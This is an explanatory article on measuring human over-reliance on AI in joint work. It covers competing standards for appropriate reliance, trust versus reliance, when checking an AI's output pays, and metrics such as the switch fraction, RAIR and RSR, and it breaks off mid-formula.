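# Measuring human over-reliance on AI in joint work and giving feedback on it

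## What over-reliance on AI means and what has to be measured

Over-reliance on AI means using an AI system's output more than some standard of good work allows, for example by accepting a wrong diagnosis or handing over a task the user needed to practise. Psychologists and engineers studied the same problem in people using autopilots and ships' navigation systems long before language models existed. It has become harder to identify now that people write reports, make decisions and build software together with an AI, because the finished product shows little about who did what.

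Suppose a consultancy asks an analyst for a twenty-page report on the nursing shortage. She picks the question, throws out the AI's first outline and writes the recommendations herself. The AI drafts everything else, about four fifths of the words, with forty references. She checks the figures against the hospital data and fixes two errors. She does not look up the references, three of which do not exist.

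She contributed a good deal to the report, though she wrote only a fifth of the words. She relied on the AI heavily for the prose and completely for the references. Whether that was too much depends on the part of the report. Few editors would mind the AI's prose, since she read it and checked its numbers, but she didn't search for the titles of the references, though a search would have exposed the three fakes. The twenty pages don't show whether she could have written the report alone. If she had been writing such reports for ten years before she had an AI, she probably could have, only more slowly. A new graduate could have produced the same report by the same steps and be unable to write one without the AI.

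The four answers can differ considerably. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, studied a woman without formal software training who used coding agents, AI programs that write and revise code over many steps, to build a platform for a healthcare practice. She could not have built it alone, and she relied on the agents for the code and much of its technical review. Yet she contributed a lot by describing the features, approving or revising the plans and trying the results in a test environment, and no change went live without her approval. The routine also included deliberately recreating failures to confirm that the tests caught them. Her checks worked well for things she could see, such as a page or a workflow, but less well for hidden parts. For example, several monitors tracked steps in the backup process without establishing that a usable backup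 existed. The same degree of reliance was therefore arguably fine for the scheduling page but too much for the backups.

Mistakes of this sort have been reported at large consulting firms. Deloitte allegedly cited fake studies under real researchers' names in a healthcare report for a Canadian province (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). KPMG withdrew a report in June 2026 after several organisations said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). In November, Accenture was accused of publishing as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*). Ordinary users do not visibly check much either. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked at 368,644 replies to chatbot answers that made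 a checkable claim or recommendation, and found that users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. Not all the other replies show over-reliance, since many of the answers may have been right and users can look things up in another window without leaving a trace. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) had three language models label 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents, and found that the number involving over-reliance has risen as AI has spread. Part of that rise may come from wider use of AI and more reporting.

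### The terms

Reliance is the extent to which a person's final work follows or uses what the AI supplied. It is a behaviour, so an observer could in principle record it. Contribution is the ideas, decisions, wording and checking that the person added to the joint product. A person can contribute more without relying less, because checking the AI's work counts as a contribution even when it leads to no changes. If the analyst had looked up all forty references and found that every one was real, she would not have changed a word. She would have relied on the AI's text as much as she did before, but contributed more.

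Over-reliance means relying on AI more than a chosen standard allows, under-reliance means relying on it less than the standard calls for, and appropriate reliance means meeting the standard. In experiments where each question has a right answer, researchers usually take the standard from the answer key. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim and colleagues use a wider definition that also covers delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. A student who has an AI solve every homework problem correctly has over-relied only under the wider definition. Because researchers use several competing standards, a claim that someone over-relied is incomplete without the standard used to judge it.

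Under-reliance deserves the same attention because it has drawbacks too. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

How much people rely on AI is also distinct from how they rely on it. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) separates the intensity of reliance, meaning how often and how widely a student uses the AI, from its type, which depends on who controls the ideas and how critically the student judges the output before using it. If two analysts accept the same correct paragraph, one after checking it and the other after glancing at its length, a score based on the result rates them equally. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) criticizes most current measures for this,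 because they cannot distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance".

Automation bias, one cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divides the errors this bias produces into omission and commission errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Skitka had 80 students do the monitoring and tracking work of a simulated flight, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. She told the aided students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students using it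 missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average.

The aided students still got more of the hundred events right overall, 88.67 against 83.68. The tool caused a new kind of mistake but helped on balance, so doing badly when the machine is wrong does not by itself show that someone should have used it less.

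Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found automation bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Under the EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables human overseers to stay aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. The article sets no level at which reliance becomes excessive. Skitka's students relied too much on an aid they knew could fail, which suggests that awareness may do little to prevent over-reliance.

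### Trust and reliance

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, and most later work has kept this distinction. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust and reliance tend to go together, and people often speak of over-reliance as trusting AI too much.

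Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. In Lee and See's example of trust without reliance, an operator trusts the automation and intends to use it but doesn't have time to engage it. An example of reliance without trust comes from *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026), in which a student called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Pal and colleagues interviewed only eight graduate students, so this case shows that reliance without trust happens, but not how common it is. Skitka's aided students are another example. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 82% when it was 94%, and still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

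A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a record of what people did. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites an experiment in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI but not how much they trusted it. It also warns that lowering trust may lead people to avoid the AI altogether instead of helping them make better choices about when to use it.

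The interviews also partly conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' claim that over-reliance is typically unintentional and comes from misplaced trust or expectations. Another of the eight students knew that AI makes mistakes, liked being able to ask without anyone judging, and admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". Some people seem to over-rely on AI knowingly, more because of convenience and embarrassment than because of a false belief about its accuracy.

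### From one piece of advice to a long conversation

Most of what researchers know about reliance comes from the judge-advisor setting, which they first used to study advice between people. In this setting, a judge has a decision to make, an advisor offers a recommendation, and the judge decides what to do with it. In studies of AI, the person is the judge and the AI is the advisor.

In the more informative version, the judge commits to a first answer before seeing any advice. Suppose a loan officer marks an application "reject", the AI recommends "approve", and she ends on "approve". The advice probably changed her mind. Without her first answer, an observer would see only that she and the AI agreed, and couldn't tell whether she had followed it or had thought so all along. Researchers use the change between the two answers to compute measures such as the switch fraction, which is how often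 people change to the AI's answer, and the weight of advice, which is how far they shift a numerical estimate towards it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used such a sequential procedure. Twenty also drew on novices, so the results may not apply to professionals.

The analyst's report fits this arrangement badly. She never wrote a first draft, so there is nothing to compare the final one with. She kept one paragraph, rewrote the next and may have adopted the AI's framing of the problem without noticing. There was also no single correct report to judge hers against. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the overseer's job has grown as AI has changed. With older systems, a person had to judge one output, such as a risk score. Generative systems produce long texts or programs that often have no single correct answer to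 compare them with, and agents carry out many steps, faster than the user can meaningfully review them.

Agents complicate measurement further because users have to judge what the agents do as well as what they produce. A coding agent may delete a file or send data somewhere, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of such actions may never appear in the finished code. The paper also cites usage data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users switched on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Someone who counted only approvals would conclude that experience makes people lax, the opposite of what the interruptions suggest.

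Ibrahim and colleagues trace the measurement gaps to three properties of language models:

- **Interactive use.** A conversation has no single moment of decision. The AI's influence builds up over many turns, through framing and wording as well as outright suggestions, and measures that need a clean separation between the person's part and the AI's have nothing to hold on to.
- **Complex text outputs.** Agreement and switching presuppose a known right answer and a recommendation that one takes or leaves. With a text, people may rely on a phrase, a sentence or the choice of topic, and reject the rest. If a user accepts the AI's argument but not the recommendation it supports, it is unclear whether she relied on it.
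- **General purpose.** The same assistant debugs code and gives advice on marriages. Code can fail a test, but advice on a marriage has no agreed benchmark, so the line between enough reliance and too much shifts with the task.

To address these gaps, they propose tracking adoption turn by turn and comparing a user's drafts with the final text, either by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) or by similarity of meaning. They would also record signs of checking, such as clicks on sources. Where no answer key exists, they would look at outcomes, if necessary weeks later, and count it as over-reliance when a person relied on the AI and did not get the result they wanted.

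Under that last proposal, oddly, a patient who follows sound advice and is unlucky has over-relied, and a gambler who follows foolish advice and wins has relied appropriately. The luck may average out over many cases, but it will not in feedback to one person about one decision.

### Who wants to know

The analyst needs to know which references and which paragraph are at issue, preferably before the next report goes out. She can tolerate a measure that is sometimes wrong, because she knows what she did and can ignore a false alarm. Her manager has to answer for the report and perhaps decide whether to give her a harder one. That decision requires a judgement about her, and if it is mistaken she could lose the assignment. A teacher would care less about the report than about what its writer can do without the AI. A consultancy may not care about that at all, as long as the software stays available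 and the work is right.

The AI's developer wants to know what patterns appear across many users and which product features encourage them. *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil, 2025), written at Microsoft, contains a series of questions to help product teams work out what over-reliance would look like in their own product. Mitchell and colleagues say that developers should build in pauses, as well as displays that help people keep track of what an agent is doing, while the organisations that deploy it should train and rotate their staff and preserve their skills.

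A measure that is useful to one of these parties can be useless or unfair when another uses it. Biswas and Lin's 28.7% is better suited to a developer. They had a language model sort the users' replies, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the sampled replies that it had labelled as checks or challenges. Nobody estimated how many real checks the model missed. The figure may still be good enough for comparing the effects of different kinds of answer across hundreds of thousands of replies. It would be no basis for telling one employee that she never checks her sources, because the model may have missed her checks or she may have made them outside the conversation.

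## Deciding when heavy reliance is appropriate

Five standards for appropriate reliance cover most of what people want from someone who works with an AI. The outcome standard is whether the person accepted the AI's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The expectation standard is whether following the advice was the better choice given the evidence available at the time. The other three are whether the person kept the understanding or skill they need, whether they can explain the work and answer for it, and whether they used the AI in the way they want to on reflection. Researchers have worked out the first two standards in some detail. The other three are less developed, though they matter more for a good deal of real work.

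### Outcome and expectation

Experiments often use the outcome standard because an answer key makes it easy to apply. The standard also focuses attention on the cases where harm occurs, such as a tumour the AI missed, even when average results are good.

The main weakness of the outcome standard is that its verdicts depend on luck. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two loan applications with identical details. The AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, and the loan officer approves both, but one of them defaults. Under the outcome standard, the officer relied appropriately once and over-relied once, although the files gave her no way to tell which borrower would default. Under the expectation standard, the two decisions get the same verdict. Fok and Weld also describe a person who gets 60% of her decisions right and, when unsure, follows an AI that gets 99.999%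 right. If she follows it in the one case in 100,000 where it is wrong, she has over-relied by the outcome standard, though hardly anyone would want her to act differently next time.

Fok and Weld therefore prefer to ask whether the AI was likely to do better than the person. The evidence may be just their track records, but it can also include details of the case. A camera's automatic exposure usually works but often fails on snow, so experienced photographers override it there. What the AI recommends can also be evidence. Someone who knows that an AI hardly ever raises a false alarm can accept its alarms and check its all-clears more carefully.

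By this standard, a very high rate of following the AI can be correct. Suppose an AI gets 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, a person gets 60% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 questions, they will disagree on 42, and the AI will be right on 36 of them. If the person can't tell which six disagreements she is right about, she should follow the AI every time, which gives her 90 correct answers. Now suppose she overrides it in half of the disagreements, at random, to show independence. She corrects three wrong answers but replaces 18 right ones with wrong ones, so her score falls to 75. A measure that counted only the wrong AI answers she accepted would still show an improvement, because that number falls from ten to seven.

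Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formally define this idea in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and compare the person's rate of siding with the AI to that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information. In the example, the rational rate is 100%, or 86% if she can somehow recognise her six good answers. Guo and colleagues also found that the outcome definition leads researchers to contradict themselves. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, researchers naturally conclude that people followed it too little. But when they count the errors in such experiments, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people followed it too much.

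Real people behave a lot like the woman who overrides at random. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right in exactly 75% of the cases the researchers selected. Average accuracy in the four groups ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%, depending on how much the AI's display revealed. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so someone who always agreed with the AI would have been more accurate than the average participant in any group. The most accurate group also accepted more wrong advice than the least accurate one (16.1% of trials against 14.1%).

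Raees and Papangelis take the opposite view. They say a user who follows a highly accurate system on everything is merely complying with it, which isn't appropriate reliance even if it produces the best results. They have a point, because such a user might keep following the system after it broke. That seems a good reason to test whether she would notice an error, but not to want her to override an AI that is usually right.

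A more practical weakness of the expectation standard is that somebody has to know the error rates for this kind of task and this version of the AI. The standard also excuses people who don't check. If 95% of an AI's references are real, each one taken alone is a good bet, so by this standard an analyst who looked up none of her forty references did nothing wrong, even though she knew she could look one up in two minutes. The evidence "available at the time" therefore has to include what a quick check would have shown.

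### Skill, accountability and the person's own wishes

The new graduate who can write the nursing report only with an AI meets the outcome and expectation standards if the AI is reliable and she checks its references. By the skill standard, she relies on it too much if her job will require her to write or judge reports by herself. One argument for the skill standard is that the AI may be unavailable one day. Another is that judging the AI's work takes some of the skill she would have built by doing the work herself.

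It is hard to say which skills are worth keeping. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of calculators, which have made people slower at mental arithmetic. They suggest that this matters little, because calculators are very reliable, the lost skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They worry more about language models, which are less reliable across their range of uses and could weaken broad abilities such as critical reasoning, including the ability to notice that the model is wrong. Anyone who applies the standard without naming the skill and saying why it matters will condemn a lot of harmless convenience. Heavy use also doesn't prove that a skill has been lost, since some learners have an AI write most of their code and still understand it.

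Accountability concerns whether a person can explain and defend the work afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that an AI had made up. Their mistake by the outcome standard was to accept fake cases. But even if all six had been real, the lawyers would have over-relied by the accountability standard if they hadn't read them, because they could not have answered a judge's questions. Clients, courts and patients need a person who can give reasons and put things right, even when the AI has a good track record.

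People can fake accountability fairly easily, however. A manager can sign a report she doesn't understand, and the AI that wrote it can also write her a fluent defence of it. The standard can also reduce accuracy, because a doctor who may use only diagnoses she can explain will sometimes have to use her own when the AI's is better.

In some tasks people answer to nobody, and there may be no single correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes of personal and moral advice. Suppose a man has an AI write his speech for his sister's wedding. The speech goes down well, he has no need to become a speechwriter, and no one will ask him to justify it. But he had wanted to say it in his own words, so by his own standard he relied too much. A cousin who also had an AI write his speech, but never cared who wrote it, did not rely too much by his. The argument for judging reliance by people's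 own wishes is that there is little else to judge it by in such tasks, and that outsiders are likely to impose their own tastes.

People's wishes about how much to rely on an AI can also change. Someone who has used an assistant every day for a year may have come to want whatever is easiest, so a wish they wrote down beforehand is a safer guide than one they report afterward. A person's wishes can't settle the matter when the harm would fall on others. A surgeon's preference for an AI's plan, for example, is not evidence that the plan is good for the patient.

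### When the AI is better than the person

The hardest case for any scheme that values human judgement is when the AI is better at the task, so the person's interventions make the result worse on average. The evidence suggests this is common.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments they discuss, the AI was 73% accurate at two different tasks. People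 scored 81% alone at classifying birds and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. *AutoAnalysis*, published by the same researchers in October 2026, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. As in the earlier experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI by itself. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so its results probably lag behind the best current models.

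Recent medical experiments mostly agree. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians dermatology questions, first without help and then with an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The AI scored 86.4% on the pool of questions from which the study drew. It ran on a fairly modest open-weight model, and with GPT-5 the same system scored 93.0% on the wider question set, which would leave a physician even less to correct. In *RareLens* (2026), a model for rare diseases handled 21.3% of cases successfully from start to finish, compared with 10.0% for physicians who used it and 0.8% for physicians alone.

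Telling people how accurate an AI is may not be enough to make them rely on it when they should. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people with help from a 90%-accurate model detected lies with 76% accuracy, even though they could see information about the model's accuracy and confidence.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *From Tool to Teammate*. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians to consult an AI before or after forming their own view of a case, and the AI could compare the two assessments and list where they differed. Clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 85% and those who consulted it second scored 82%, against 75% with conventional resources. Both groups came close to the AI's own score, which was 87% according to the paper's results section (the abstract gives 90%). The AI was not significantly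 better than the clinicians who used it, but that comparison included only 30 AI answers and could have missed a modest gap.

People may still do better than the AI on cases where it is weak. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters beat an AI at judging whether statements were true when the test included only statements on which the AI was less confident. So it can make sense to send low-confidence cases to a person and let the AI decide the rest. This plan fails if the AI is confidently wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all 66% accurate, and participants were more likely to beat both the AI and their own unaided score when the AI's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. The plan can also fail if people see the AI's answer too soon. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on low-confidence questions, people who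 saw the model's answers adopted more than half of the wrong ones.

A person can also contribute information that the AI doesn't have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the best arrangement (person alone, AI alone or both) depends on how much their information overlaps and whether the person accounts for the overlap. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient has information that an AI reading the scan lacks. If she has only read the same scan, she has much less to add, and she will become overconfident if she treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation.

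How the work is organised also seems to matter. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of the 74 had conditions in which participants learned the right answers during the task. When participants got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, people and AI together tended to outperform either alone, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. When participants got explanations without feedback, the two together did clearly worse. Both findings are correlations, but they suggest that the poor average result comes partly from giving people no chance to learn when the AI fails.

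Other reasons for keeping a person involved have little to do with average accuracy. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied experts who use AI to score sleep recordings and found that they typically did no better than the AI at identifying single events. It still defends keeping them, because people cope better with unusual cases, can be held responsible, and can find biases and help improve the system. These are good reasons to have people audit the AI and handle exceptions, but not to have someone second-guess every answer from an AI that is better than they are. If reviewers can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, their approval only gives the appearance of oversight.

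### When checking pays

Second-guessing an answer is different from checking it against something. A check is worth making when

chance of an error × harm it would do × chance of catching it > cost of the check.

Suppose that 5% of the AI's references are fake, and that publishing a fake one would lead to ten hours of apologies and corrections. If the analyst can look up a reference in two minutes and doing so exposes 95% of fakes, each check saves an expected 0.05 × 600 × 0.95 = 28.5 minutes. Checking would take more time than it saves only if fewer than about one reference in 285 were fake. For the AI's prose, suppose that one sentence in five is clumsy, that a clumsy sentence wastes a minute of readers' time, and that a careful second reading catches 80% of clumsy sentences. That reading saves about ten seconds per sentence, so if it takes thirty, she should leave the sentence alone.

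A check can pass the rule even when a better one exists, so one should compare the net savings of the available checks. Glancing down the list for odd titles might take six seconds a reference and catch a tenth of the fakes. That passes easily because it saves three minutes on average, but looking the reference up would save 26.5 minutes after subtracting the time the lookup takes.

It also leaves out the risk that a check turns a right answer into a wrong one. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, overriding the AI corrected 9.7 answers in every hundred and spoiled 20.8, so the overrides did more harm than good even before counting the time they took. Looking up a reference carries almost no such risk, because the library catalogue shows whether it exists. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanations help when they let people check its answer. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and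 draws the path, anyone can trace it in seconds, whereas a list of the factors behind a prediction that someone will reoffend doesn't show whether the prediction is right. In the studies they reviewed, explanations clearly helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone only when the explanations made the answer easy to verify.

How long to check is a separate question. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to find a fault. In his example, a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if the draft goes out with it. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain a fault. If 5% do, the best plan is to check for about nine minutes, and 0.85% of drafts will still go out with a fault. If an improved AI lowers the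 rate to 1%, the best plan is to check for less than a minute, and the share that go out with a fault will again be 0.85%. A better AI therefore shortens checking but does not reduce the share of faulty drafts that go out until its own fault rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

Overestimating an AI's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. With the same figures, and an AI that errs in more than 8.5% of drafts, someone who believes it is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed faults are counted. Someone who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about seven. It would take 352 audited drafts in a row without a fault to be 95% confident that checking is no longer worth the time. These results come from a model, not a study of people, but they are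 a decent reason for caution with an unfamiliar AI. It is also easy to see why people check too little, since the analyst spends the two minutes checking and the client often bears most of the ten hours lost to a missed fault.

### Choosing a standard and writing it down

It is best to write the standard down before the work starts, because afterwards everyone knows how it turned out. A page is enough for most work:

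1. Divide the task into parts whose errors differ in cost or in how easily someone could catch them.
2. Choose a main standard for each part. For repeated decisions that eventually prove right or wrong, such as loans or diagnoses, judge people by expectation, and use the outcomes to keep the AI's track record up to date. For coursework and training, use skill, and name the skill. For work that someone signs or defends, use accountability. For personal and creative choices that affect nobody else, use the person's own stated wishes.
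3. For each part, estimate the four quantities in the checking rule, and state which check the person must make and what they may accept unread.
4. Say which standard wins if two conflict. In a hospital, the patient's outcome should come before a trainee's practice, so the trainee can practise on old cases.
5. Record where the error rates came from, and revise them when the AI or the task changes.

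For the nursing report, the consultancy might write: "Open every reference and confirm that it supports the claim. Check every figure against the hospital data. Accept the AI's prose after one reading. The analyst writes the recommendations and must be able to defend each of them to the client without the AI. First-year analysts also draft one section of each report unaided."

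## Measuring reliance when the AI recommends an answer

Reliance is easiest to measure when an AI recommends one answer to a question and someone can check which answer was right. In these cases, researchers usually follow a two-stage, or sequential, procedure in which the person records a first answer, sees the AI's recommendation (sometimes with an explanation), and records a final answer.

Suppose a bank wants to know how well a loan officer uses an AI that predicts whether borrowers will repay. The bank gives her 100 old applications whose outcomes it knows. Her first answers are right in 70 cases, and the AI is right in 80. They disagree on 30 applications, and the AI is right on 20 of those. She switches to the AI's answer in 16 of the 20, but also in six of the ten where she had been right. When the AI agrees with her, she keeps her answer. She finishes with 80 right answers, ten more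 than she started with and as many as the AI.

She overruled the AI eight times and was right four of those times, and she gave up six right answers. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the AI helped her and that she added nothing to it.

### Eight cases and three ways to label them

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible cases. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of labelling these cases. The fourth column gives the loan officer's numbers.

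| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 | over-reliance | – | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | appropriate reliance | – | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 4 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
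| wrong | right | right | 16 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 6 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 4 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | 0 | under-reliance | – | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | 60 | appropriate reliance | – | beneficial reliance |

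Ten of the 22 studies used the traditional view, which applies the outcome standard to the final answer and ignores the first. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced. It covers only the four cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both. The remaining two studies used the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm. They label all eight cases and, rather confusingly, use "beneficial over-reliance" for cases where someone corrects a mistake with the AI's help.

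The traditional and appropriateness views differ most over the ten cases in the first row, where the officer and the AI made the same mistake. By the traditional view, she over-relied in all ten. But she had given those answers before she saw any advice, so the AI didn't mislead her. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between an AI leading a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis and the physician having missed it anyway. They also point out that when all three answers are the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which studies advice on problems where one answer is much more common than the other, leaves these cases out for the same reason.

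Leaving them out has a drawback, though, because the AI's agreement can do harm that the two-stage procedure cannot detect. For example, an officer who was unsure of her first answer might have looked at the file again if the AI had not agreed with her. Still, the appropriateness view seems better for judging an individual, because it counts only the cases in which the person's decision about the advice affected the result. The traditional view is mainly useful when nobody recorded a first answer.

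### From counts to rates

Most of the standard measures are fractions of the counts in the table. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), an experiment on performance feedback, gives most of the formulas. RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 92 ÷ 100 = 0.92 |
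| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ disagreements | 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73 |
| Over-reliance rate | wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80 |
| Under-reliance rate | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 4 ÷ 80 = 0.05 |
| RAIR | switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80 |
| RSR | right first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40 |
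| Accuracy after disagreement | right final answers ÷ disagreements | 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67 |

The loan officer's agreement fraction of 92% overstates her reliance on the AI, because in 70 of those 92 cases she had reached the same answer by herself. It is also a poor measure of how good her decisions were. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and a person who follows it two thirds of the time. The person gets every case right if they override the AI only when it is wrong, but only a third right if they override it only when it is right. The loan officer overrode the AI in eight cases, so her final accuracy could have been anywhere from 72% to 88%.

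Researchers divide by different totals when they calculate an "over-reliance rate", so a rate published without its denominator is close to useless. The officer's 100 decisions give four different rates. The table's version is 80%. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis count only the right answers she gave up and divide them by all disagreements, which gives 6 ÷ 30, or 20%. (Their under-reliance rate, with the same denominator, is 4 ÷ 30, or 13%.) Dividing the six by the ten cases in which the AI could have misled her gives 60%, which is 1 − RSR. Mishra and colleagues reported accepted wrong advice as a share of all trials, which in her case would be 16%.

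RAIR and RSR need to be read together, because someone who always switches has a perfect RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has the reverse. A person who can't tell good advice from bad will switch equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, so her RAIR will equal 1 − RSR. The officer switched in 80% of the cases where the AI was right and 60% of those where it was wrong, so she had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much.

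The same comparison changes the reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. Without these explanations, participants switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of the cases where it would have corrected them (the average RAIR) and in 28.1% of those where it would have misled them (an average RSR of 71.9%). This is about what one would expect from people switching at random, although Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the switching rates were 38.9% and 30.6%, so those participants were slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. Their accuracy rose by 2.5 points after the advice, while the other group's fell by 1.6.

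Schemmer and colleagues also describe the low RAIR as severe under-reliance. That is true by the outcome standard, since people rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them, but arguably not by the expectation standard. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked the reviews so that its advice was right exactly half the time, while participants' first answers were right about 55% of the time. So when participants disagreed with the AI on these reviews, they were right slightly more often than it was, and someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done best to ignore it.

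Researchers often include extra wrong advice like this, because otherwise they would see few cases where the AI could mislead anyone. RAIR and RSR can still apply to ordinary work, because each is a rate within one kind of case, unless participants notice the errors and start to distrust the AI. Agreement, switching and final accuracy depend on the mix of cases, so their values in such an experiment don't apply to ordinary work.

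A second experiment shows why both numbers are necessary. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to name the species of birds in 12 photographs, with advice from an AI that was right about seven of them. Participants who saw no explanation had an average RAIR of 41.1% and an RSR of 88.8%. Those who saw similar photographs with the important parts highlighted averaged 50.4% and 72.7%. They gave up far more right answers, and their accuracy improved slightly less (5.5 points, against 7.2 without an explanation), so looking only at their higher RAIR would give the false impression that the explanations helped.

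The dominance view replaces the two fractions with odds ratios. Its measure of automation bias, as Casolin and colleagues give it, compares the odds that the AI misled the person with the odds that she resisted it. If N is the number of cases, M the cases in which she gave up a right answer for a wrong one, and K those in which she kept a right answer against wrong advice, then

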